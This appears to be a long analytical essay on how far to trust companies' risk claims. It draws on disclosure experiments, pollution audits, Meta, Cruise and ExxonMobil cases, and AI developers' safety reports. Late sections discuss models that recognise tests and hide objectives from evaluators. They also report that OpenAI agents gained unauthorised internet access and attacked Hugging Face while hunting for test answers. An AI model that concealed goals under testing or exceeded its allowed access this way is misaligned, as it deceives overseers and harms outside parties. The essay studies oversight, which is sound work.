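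Listeners find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. Cain and Moore asked 112 students whether the population of the United States, then about 281 million, was above or below a suggested figure, and then asked them to estimate it. The suggestion was 50% too high for some students and 50% too low for others. Some students also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. On this and similar questions, the students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

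One flaw in the coin-jar experiment is that the students generally underestimated how much money the jars held. The average jar held $18.16, and estimators with honest advisers guessed nearly $4 too low. Inflated advice therefore pushed guesses towards the truth, and estimators whose advisers had a hidden conflict did about as well as those with honest advisers. When the conflict was disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses missed widely in both directions. Cain tried to correct for the underestimation by measuring errors against the honest advisers' private estimates instead of the actual amounts. On that measure, the average error was $3.41 with honest advisers, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the measured harm from disclosure depend partly on other students' guesses.

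A second experiment avoided most of the problem by using house prices, which the advisers could estimate fairly well. It had 261 participants and used four houses near the campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Those with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, whether or not they disclosed their incentives. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested about $255,000. This time the estimators' discounting was statistically significant and tended to make their guesses more accurate. But the advisers again exaggerated more after disclosing, even though each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds.

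### Replications and replies

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online with photographs of jars. He used the average suggestions from the original study in place of live advisers, so his results concern only how people respond to advice. Disclosure could help people when the adviser knew little more than they did, but it harmed them when the adviser knew much more. It could also hurt people whose adviser gave sound advice despite a conflict, which Robertson thought was the more common case.

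An AI developer knows far more about its unreleased model than almost anyone outside the company, so readers of its claims are closer to the situation in which disclosure did harm. They already know that the company sells the product, and being told again doesn't help them work out how far to adjust its estimate. Estimators in the coin-jar study knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high guess, but readers of a developer's warning often can't be sure whether the developer wants them to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

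Other studies have found that disclosure can improve advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, list three, published between 2009 and 2019, alongside others in which people felt pressured to follow advice they didn't trust. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

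Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This matters for companies because an employee with shares in an AI developer may sincerely believe a reassurance that an outsider with the same evidence would not. A reader who looks only for deliberate lies will trust such a statement too much.

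Robertson found that nothing improved people's guesses more than access to an unbiased adviser. Disclosure also helped when such an adviser was available, presumably because people could then consult someone else. But people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so he doubted that they would buy enough of it. In many industries, an auditor is supposed to provide the unbiased second opinion, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor.

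### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that arrangement changes. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for a false report, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

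Nobody involved thought the system worked. The regulator believed the reports were too inaccurate to use and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit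 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had no warning of these checks, and the results didn't affect their pay. For soot and other fine particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

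Some of the cleanest plants had pollution readings well below what their auditors had reported. A simple explanation is that the auditors hadn't measured anything and wrote down a number that wouldn't attract attention. An auditor who wanted only to flatter a client would have had no reason to overstate its pollution.

Across all the pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants were within the legal limits. The auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some of the bunching remained, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

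Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution,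 and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and most of them stayed over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed plants' behavior only where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty.

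### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much of the auditors' lying was due to clients choosing and paying them, because the new system combined random assignment, higher fixed pay from a central pool, rechecks and, later, bonuses for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, and they expected some parts to fail without the rest. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money without doing a better audit. Rechecks would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

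The experiment offers limited evidence on the separate effects of the new system's parts. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers introduced them for all these auditors at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where the client still chose and paid them, most likely because they now thought a recheck was possible there too. If so, the threat of being caught can make auditors more honest even when the client pays them.

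Outside reviewers of AI face a different mix of pressures. AI companies don't pay METR, so it lacks the Gujarat auditors' most obvious motive to please a client. But a developer that disliked one of METR's reviews could deny METR access for the next. The need for access can therefore put pressure on a reviewer much as a fee does, unless someone other than the developer decides who gets access.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and each visit took about a day. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI model, and a serious review can take weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. They also think auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their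 reputations, but note that this hasn't been enough to keep American financial reporting reliable.

### When there is no true value to check

Each of the three experiments had a right answer. The senders' numbers were fixed, the researchers knew what was in the jars, and a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. Without one, Duflo and colleagues could neither have shown that a reading was false nor have paid auditors for accuracy.

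Outsiders with access can check some of AI developers' claims about risk in the same way. They can rerun a benchmark, look up whether a safety filter was on, or compare an incident report with the computer logs. Rechecking a random sample of such claims, without telling the company which ones, would closely resemble what the engineering colleges did.

No instrument, however, can measure the overall risk of a new model. If a developer calls the risk of catastrophe very low and a reviewer calls it moderate, there is no reading to check them against. Paying reviewers for accuracy wouldn't help, because their accuracy could only be judged against another reviewer's opinion, and they would earn most by predicting that opinion.

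Surprise inspections are also less useful for AI models. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day, but it couldn't prepare for an unannounced recheck. An AI model may recognise a test from the test itself, even if nobody has warned its developer.

Outsiders would also struggle to find the kind of pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. One reading just under the limit would have looked like an ordinary pass, and only hundreds of them together showed that something was wrong. A developer that releases a few major models a year and changes its tests between them may never produce enough comparable results for anyone to notice if its models always score just below the threshold for concern.

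## Internal records: what companies knew and what they said

A company's internal records can show whether a public statement was a lie or an honest error only if the records and the statement concern the same thing. In the most famous case from a technology company, they often concerned different things.

### Instagram's research on teenagers

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents from Facebook, Instagram's owner, now called Meta. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had supplied them. They included at least three years of research into how Instagram affected young users, for which Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* lists focus groups, diary studies and surveys of tens of thousands of people. One slide from 2019 became notorious for its headline, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Four months before the leak, Instagram's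 head, Adam Mosseri, had said research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small".

The company replied that the Journal had misread the slides. Raychoudhury (2021), then Facebook's head of research, wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the researchers had asked teenagers whether they struggled with any of 12 issues, and had asked those who did whether Instagram made the issue better, worse or neither. The "one in three" were therefore a third of the girls who already had body image problems, and another 22% of those girls said Instagram made them feel better. On the other 11 issues, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The Journal had also reported that 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 6% of American ones, traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury put this at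 about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or roughly 26 out of 2,605.

She was right that the slide's headline overstated its result, although the Journal had mentioned that the research concerned girls with these problems. She also pointed out that the research did not measure cause and effect, but that weakens her own side's argument just as much. If teenagers can't reliably tell whether Instagram is making them sadder, they can't reliably tell whether it is making them happier. The surveys were therefore not a good basis for Mosseri to call the effects small or for his critics to call them large.

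Raychoudhury added that the slides deliberately highlighted the worst results because the researchers were looking for things to fix. Staff whose job is to find problems will write alarming slides even at a company whose product does little harm, so a leaked internal document is not automatically more accurate than a press release.

The evidence on compulsive use is harder for Meta to explain away. In 2021 Mosseri told Congress that he didn't believe the research suggested the company's products were addictive, and Antigone Davis, its head of safety, said she disagreed with calling them addictive. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares these denials with the company's files. A 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being described addiction as common on Instagram, especially among older girls. That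 year, staff also sent Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, an email, copied to Mosseri, with statistics about "problematic use", meaning use that people feel they can't control and that disrupts their lives. Zuckerberg later agreed under oath that Meta knew this was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

Meta argued that its executives' denials of addiction could not be false because the standard psychiatric manuals contain no diagnosis of social media addiction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded, because the executives had denied addiction in general terms and a jury could reasonably take them to mean that Meta had not designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively. She left that question to a jury and made no finding on any particular statement, since neither side had told her exactly which statements were in dispute.

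Meta and the states both exploited the vagueness of "addictive". Meta could deny a clinical disorder while its staff discussed teenagers who couldn't put their phones down, and the states could quote an employee's casual use of the word "addiction" as if it were a diagnosis. If Mosseri had said that many teenagers reported trouble controlling their use, nobody could have accused him of hiding it.

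### Two figures for bullying

Meta regularly published estimates of how much content on its platforms broke its rules. One report put bullying and harassment at 0.05% to 0.06% of all views on Instagram. In an internal survey from roughly the same period, 28.3% of users said they had seen someone bullied there in the past week, and 8.1% said they had been the target. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* cites both sets of figures as evidence that the published reports misled parents.

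Yet both could be accurate. Suppose that 0.055% of views are of bullying posts, spread evenly among users. Someone who looks at *n* posts in a week then has this chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.99945ⁿ

The chance of seeing bullying at least once in a week reaches 28.3% at about 605 posts, or 86 a day, which is a modest amount of scrolling. Bullying presumably clusters around certain users, so the number of posts needed would be higher, but the survey also used a much looser definition. It counted seeing anyone insulted, disrespected or left out, and Tennessee itself says that most such content didn't break Instagram's rules. Claims of a hundredfold gap, like the one in International Business Times UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims*, therefore mean little, because they come from dividing a share of people by a share of views.

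Meta was clearly selective in what it disclosed about bullying. Parents want to know how likely their child is to encounter bullying this week. Meta had a survey that addressed this question, but it published a different number that sounded far more reassuring. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, raised the discrepancy with Zuckerberg and Mosseri in 2021, so both knew about it. Meta told Business Insider that its surveys don't measure "prevalence" as the company defines it. That is true, but Béjar's complaint was that Meta shouldn't use prevalence, defined that way, to reassure people.

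The Instagram slides (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, report that 51.6% of survey respondents had at least one bad experience in a week. The 22 possible bad experiences included seeing too many adverts and having the app crash, so that figure isn't a measure of harm.

A less quoted but more damaging result in the same slides comes from comparing ordinary users with a group who had not received the changes Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. The survey was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting pictures, but more worry about privacy, and the slides report no other significant difference. Executives who cited the company's safety work as a reason to trust it had evidence that users had barely noticed the changes from that half-year.

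### What the trials established

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury reached the verdict that bears most directly on Meta's credibility. It agreed with the state that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about effects on children's mental health (Fortune, 2026). The jury counted 37,500 violations on each of two counts and, according to MLex, imposed the maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375m. In August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567m (KSL, *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*). Meta said it would appeal against both decisions.

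The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of one young woman and awarded her $6m. The jurors, who were not unanimous, also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Meta has appealed against that verdict too.

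The biggest case produced the largest payment but the fewest findings. Twenty-nine states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026. In the second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, the company agreed to pay $17bn to 47 states without accepting liability (Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026)). Pathway's *Meta agrees to huge settlement in California court case* (2026) reports that the states estimated the possible penalties at about $200bn and Meta at up to $1.4 trillion. With $200bn at stake, even a one in ten chance of losing would mean an expected loss of $20bn, more than the settlement. The size of the payment is therefore very weak evidence of whether Meta lied.

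None of these cases measured Instagram's effect on the average teenager. A court can decide that a company misled people about a risk without deciding how large the risk is.

### Cruise's account of a crash

At Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, the private knowledge and the public statements were about a single crash and came less than a day apart. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

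Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard but didn't mention the dragging. The company also left the dragging out of the crash report it filed the next day with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. In video calls with officials that day, staff tried to play footage of the whole crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The staff on the calls didn't mention the dragging, though they and more than 100 other employees knew about it.

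California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard about the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise could have predicted that the agencies would talk and its omission would come to light, since it had shown or tried to show the video to both.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, as the plants in Gujarat did their auditors, though the report was still quite critical of the company. Federal prosecutors were harsher. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay $1.5m to the federal regulator and $112,500 to California's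 utilities commission.

Those penalties, about $2.1m in all, were trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10bn, but losing the permits was serious. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service at the end of 2024. A regulator that can withdraw permission to operate evidently gives a company a much stronger reason to be honest than one that can only fine it, although Cruise's managers either didn't see this in time or didn't think the omission would matter.

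### ExxonMobil's forecasts

Researchers have measured the gap between private and public claims more systematically in older industries. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every available global temperature forecast that the oil company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government forecasters, and they correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000.

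In public, the company's leaders described climate models as unproven and the science as too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared the company's internal documents with its newspaper advertorials. Among those that took a position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, about 80% of the internal documents accepted that it was, while about 80% of the advertorials expressed doubt.

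ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew, and it has a point, because its scientists published many of these findings in journals. The fairer criticism is that the company ran advertisements casting doubt on that science. "Knew" also slightly overstates the case, since these were forecasts and nobody in 1982 could check the temperature in 2020. But the executives had no better forecast that pointed the other way, and they expressed far more doubt than their own scientists did. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which campaigns against fossil fuels, helped pay for the 2023 study, but the forecasts and the temperature record are public, so anyone can redo the comparison.

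### Who found passive smoking harmless

*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the 31 written by people with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After the researchers allowed for the articles' quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status, links to the industry were the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

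Passive smoking is harmful, so authors linked to the industry gave false reassurance 94% of the time, and other authors did so 13% of the time. These rates limit how much a reader could have learned from each group's reassurances. Even if the linked authors had always called harmless substances harmless, they would have been only 1.06 times as likely to give reassurance when it was true as when it was false (100 divided by 94). For the unlinked authors, the maximum is 7.5. A reader in the 1990s could therefore have ignored the linked authors' reassurances and lost almost no information.

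This doesn't prove that tobacco money changed anyone's mind, because the industry could have sought out and funded scientists who already doubted the danger. It makes little difference to readers, who see reassuring articles either way.

In the 1980s, a laboratory in Germany ran unpublished experiments for Philip Morris on the smoke that drifts from the burning end of a cigarette. Schick and Glantz (2005), using documents that litigation had made public, reported that this smoke was about four times as toxic by weight as the smoke that smokers inhale.

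### Sponsored drug studies

Tobacco is an extreme case. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Its main results are risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
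|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 in 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 in 100 sponsored studies did. That is a real bias, but readers can still learn something from a sponsored study, which they could not from the tobacco reviews. The third row matters most for a question about safety, but its interval is so wide that sponsored studies might be much more reassuring about harms than independent ones, or somewhat less so.

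The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias must come from something those checks don't cover, such as the choice of a weak rival treatment for comparison or the decision about which results to publish. Some of the apparent bias may instead arise because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. The last row is harder to excuse, because sponsored studies' conclusions were less likely to match their own results.

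Drug companies may look better than tobacco companies partly because regulators can demand their data and refuse to approve their products. The two studies can't establish this because they covered different kinds of article on different questions. If this explanation is right, AI developers' safety claims should be more biased than drug trials wherever nobody can demand the underlying data.

### Which files become public

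Lundh and colleagues counted studies whether or not anyone had accused the sponsor of wrongdoing, but internal records tend to become public because someone has accused the company. Haugen leaked Meta's records because she thought the company was doing harm, and the states obtained more by suing it.

The cases of Meta, Cruise and ExxonMobil show how companies understate risks, but not how many do, because companies that understate risks are more likely to have their files opened. Suppose that, of 1,000 companies, 50 understate the dangers of their products, 50 exaggerate them and 900 are honest. Courts and leakers open the files of 20 of the understaters, because people have been hurt and lawyers are trying to establish who is responsible. They also open the files of 1% of the other companies, more or less by accident. Of the 30 or so sets of files opened, about two-thirds would reveal understatement,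 although only 5% of all the companies understate the dangers.

Settlements further limit the public record. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that companies that settle before trial keep their executives off the witness stand and their documents out of public view. Companies with the most embarrassing files have the most reason to settle, so the documents that reach a courtroom may not be the most damaging ones.

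Judging companies by their internal documents is also unfair to those that investigate themselves. Most of the internal documents shown to the Los Angeles jury came from Meta, and Hindustan Times linked this to the jury's decision to give Meta 70% of the blame and YouTube 30%. A platform that had never asked teenagers how they felt would have had no findings to leak. Farrell and Shavell predicted that a duty to disclose would make companies reluctant to test their products, and lawsuits create the same reluctance. Tennessee alleges that Meta responded to the risk of leaks by restricting which staff could see alarming findings.

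### Files that show exaggeration

At least one set of opened files seems to show a company exaggerating the danger of its own product. Reckitt Benckiser sold Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, as tablets. In 2012, when cheap generic tablets were nearing the market, it announced that it would withdraw its own because children might swallow them, and urged patients to switch to a film that dissolves in the mouth and was still under patent. The US Food and Drug Administration did not accept that safety required withdrawing the tablets. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged Indivior, the company that had taken over the drug, and alleged that executives knew the withdrawal was mainly meant to delay the generics. An Indivior subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2020 to the narrower offence of giving a state health programme false data on how rarely the film harmed children.

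The company could frighten people about the tablets without hurting its business because it had a more profitable product to sell them. Marcus and Sacks suspect that AI developers' warnings also have a commercial motive.

I know of no opened file that shows an AI developer privately thinking its models safer than it said.

That absence is weak evidence of sincerity. In the example above, 50 companies exaggerate and each has a one in a hundred chance of having its files opened, so there is a 60% chance that none of them is exposed. Finding no such file is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if no company exaggerates as it is if 5% do. Lawsuits over product warnings usually come from people who were injured and say they weren't warned, and hardly anyone has a reason to sue because a warning was too strong. Shareholders or competitors might, and California's ban on materially misleading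 statements about catastrophic risk from AI could in principle apply to exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances.

One early record from OpenAI points the other way. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote privately to Elon Musk and the other founders that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He had read an argument that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. OpenAI had no product to promote at the time, so the worry was probably sincere. In the same email, Sutskever called openness the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI chose to publish the email in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so this is also a case of selective disclosure.

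## Published AI safety reports: what they contain and leave out

Court cases and leaks rarely reveal an AI developer's internal files, so outsiders mostly have to judge its claims from what it chooses to publish. Several groups of researchers have tried to do this systematically by scoring developers' documents against a checklist.

### Scoring disclosure

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scores all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if the researchers found documents it had published by the end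 of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

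The scores measure what companies disclose, not whether it is true. A company that scores zero may still guard its models. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with a programme for catching disloyal employees has good reasons not to describe it. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models of their own. Conversely, a company can earn a point for restricting its staff's access to model weights by publishing a convincing description of the restrictions, even if nobody follows them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific enough for outsiders to verify.

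The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published by a Stanford-led team in 2023, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Changes in method explain some of this movement. In 2024 the team began asking developers to submit information, and much of the rise came from what they disclosed in reply. For the 2025 edition, the team added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Because the index measures disclosure, IBM's high score is not evidence that its models are safer than those of lower-scoring developers.

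*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models publicly. All but two had a model card, and 376 included some safety information. But the safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't explain how the developer had tested the model or where it had failed. The thoroughness of a card depended on who had made the model and was almost unrelated to the number of downloads. If users avoided badly documented models, as the unravelling argument requires, the more popular models should have had fuller cards.

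### Results without thresholds

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, argued that the test results in safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' conclusion that their models were not too dangerous to release. The scores were often high, and the companies seldom explained what score would have changed their conclusion.

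OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research model solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI didn't state what percentage would have been sufficient. A score of 70% would be reassuring if the limit was 90%, but not if it was 50%. Without a stated limit, OpenAI could have drawn the same conclusion from almost any score, or set the limit after seeing the result. Its second reason was that its models failed in realistic hacking scenarios unless testers supplied code for the solution, but it gave no threshold for that test either.

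Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4 could help with biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. Without that explanation, the thresholds are of little use. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the model knew more or less than an expert. OpenAI did give expert scores for most of its biology tests of o3. The model matched or beat the experts on three of the four tests, which made it harder to accept OpenAI's conclusion that it was still "on the cusp" of the high-risk level.

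### Accurate scores that mislead

Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of whether a model could do AI research. When it later gave the model credit for several attempts instead of one, the score rose to about 0.72. Such jumps are unsurprising, since a model that succeeds 15% of the time on one try has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. Users can usually try again, so the higher score is often more relevant.

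Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it on part of a research engineering benchmark, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version on the same tasks. After Meta tested one of its models for hacking ability, other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. The companies' original figures were presumably accurate for the tests they ran.

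Meta was still right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its tests weren't a good reason to believe that. If a company's tests underestimate every model, its claims that its models are safe will be correct as long as the models are weak. The company may come to trust the tests because of that record, but the same tests will also make the first dangerous model look safe.

A company can also mislead by its choice of tests, as with the benchmarks missing from the GPT-4o launch post, or by publishing too late. Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, but staff may already have been relying on it for months. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely within the company during the later stages of development. They want developers to disclose what jobs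 they give models used internally, how long the models work without human direction and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If companies publish system cards only at release, a model that a company never sells may not get one.

Developers have improved on some of this. Anthropic, for example, numbered the claims in its August 2026 risk report. Charnock and colleagues describe scores on two difficult software and research benchmarks as standard in major releases. Once a model is public, outsiders can rerun many of the tests, which limits how far a company can understate the model's abilities. They can't do that before release, when the company is deciding whether the model is safe enough.

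### What behavioural tests can establish

Clear thresholds and better elicitation would help most with claims about what a model can do. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider other claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argued that governments increasingly want evidence for such claims, but that behavioural tests can't supply it. A model that hid an objective whenever someone tested it would produce the same results as a model without one. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a reader should learn nothing from it.

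Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good enough for narrower claims, for example that a model has a particular ability or that its bias stays within certain bounds. For broader claims, they would add evidence from inside the model. One method uses *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside testers rarely have the access that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that research on models' internal workings isn't yet mature enough to verify the broader claims on its own.

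The argument is right that clean test results can't prove that a model has no hidden objective, but they provide no evidence at all (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1) only if a model with such an objective never gives itself away. Suppose that it gives itself away in one test in a hundred. Its chance of getting through 300 independent tests undetected is about 5%, so a clean record would be fairly strong evidence that a model had no hidden objective. But the tests may not be independent. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so 300 similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

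A developer's report can be honest even if its testing is limited. Developers arguably have little to gain from misleading people in a long technical document, since few customers will read it and any employee who knows better could contradict it. Charnock and colleagues add that a written disclosure gives others a record to check later claims against, and that openness can earn the trust of regulators, directors and the company's own safety staff.

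These are stronger reasons to avoid publishing falsehoods than to avoid omissions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that a developer may attract regulators' attention if it reveals how little supervision its internal models get, which gives it a motive to stay silent. Consistent with this pattern, Stein-Perlman found poor explanations, weak elicitation and missing context, but didn't accuse any company of inventing a score.

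### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to find the answers to an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI described its findings as preliminary and promised a technical report.

Journalists found this first account short on detail. According to Fortune (2026), by 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about it. OpenAI added some details on 28 July, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted them with the 23 pages Hugging Face had published. OpenAI published the full chronology on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

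| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training got unauthorised internet access | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal system | OpenAI's incident responders, who shut the system down |
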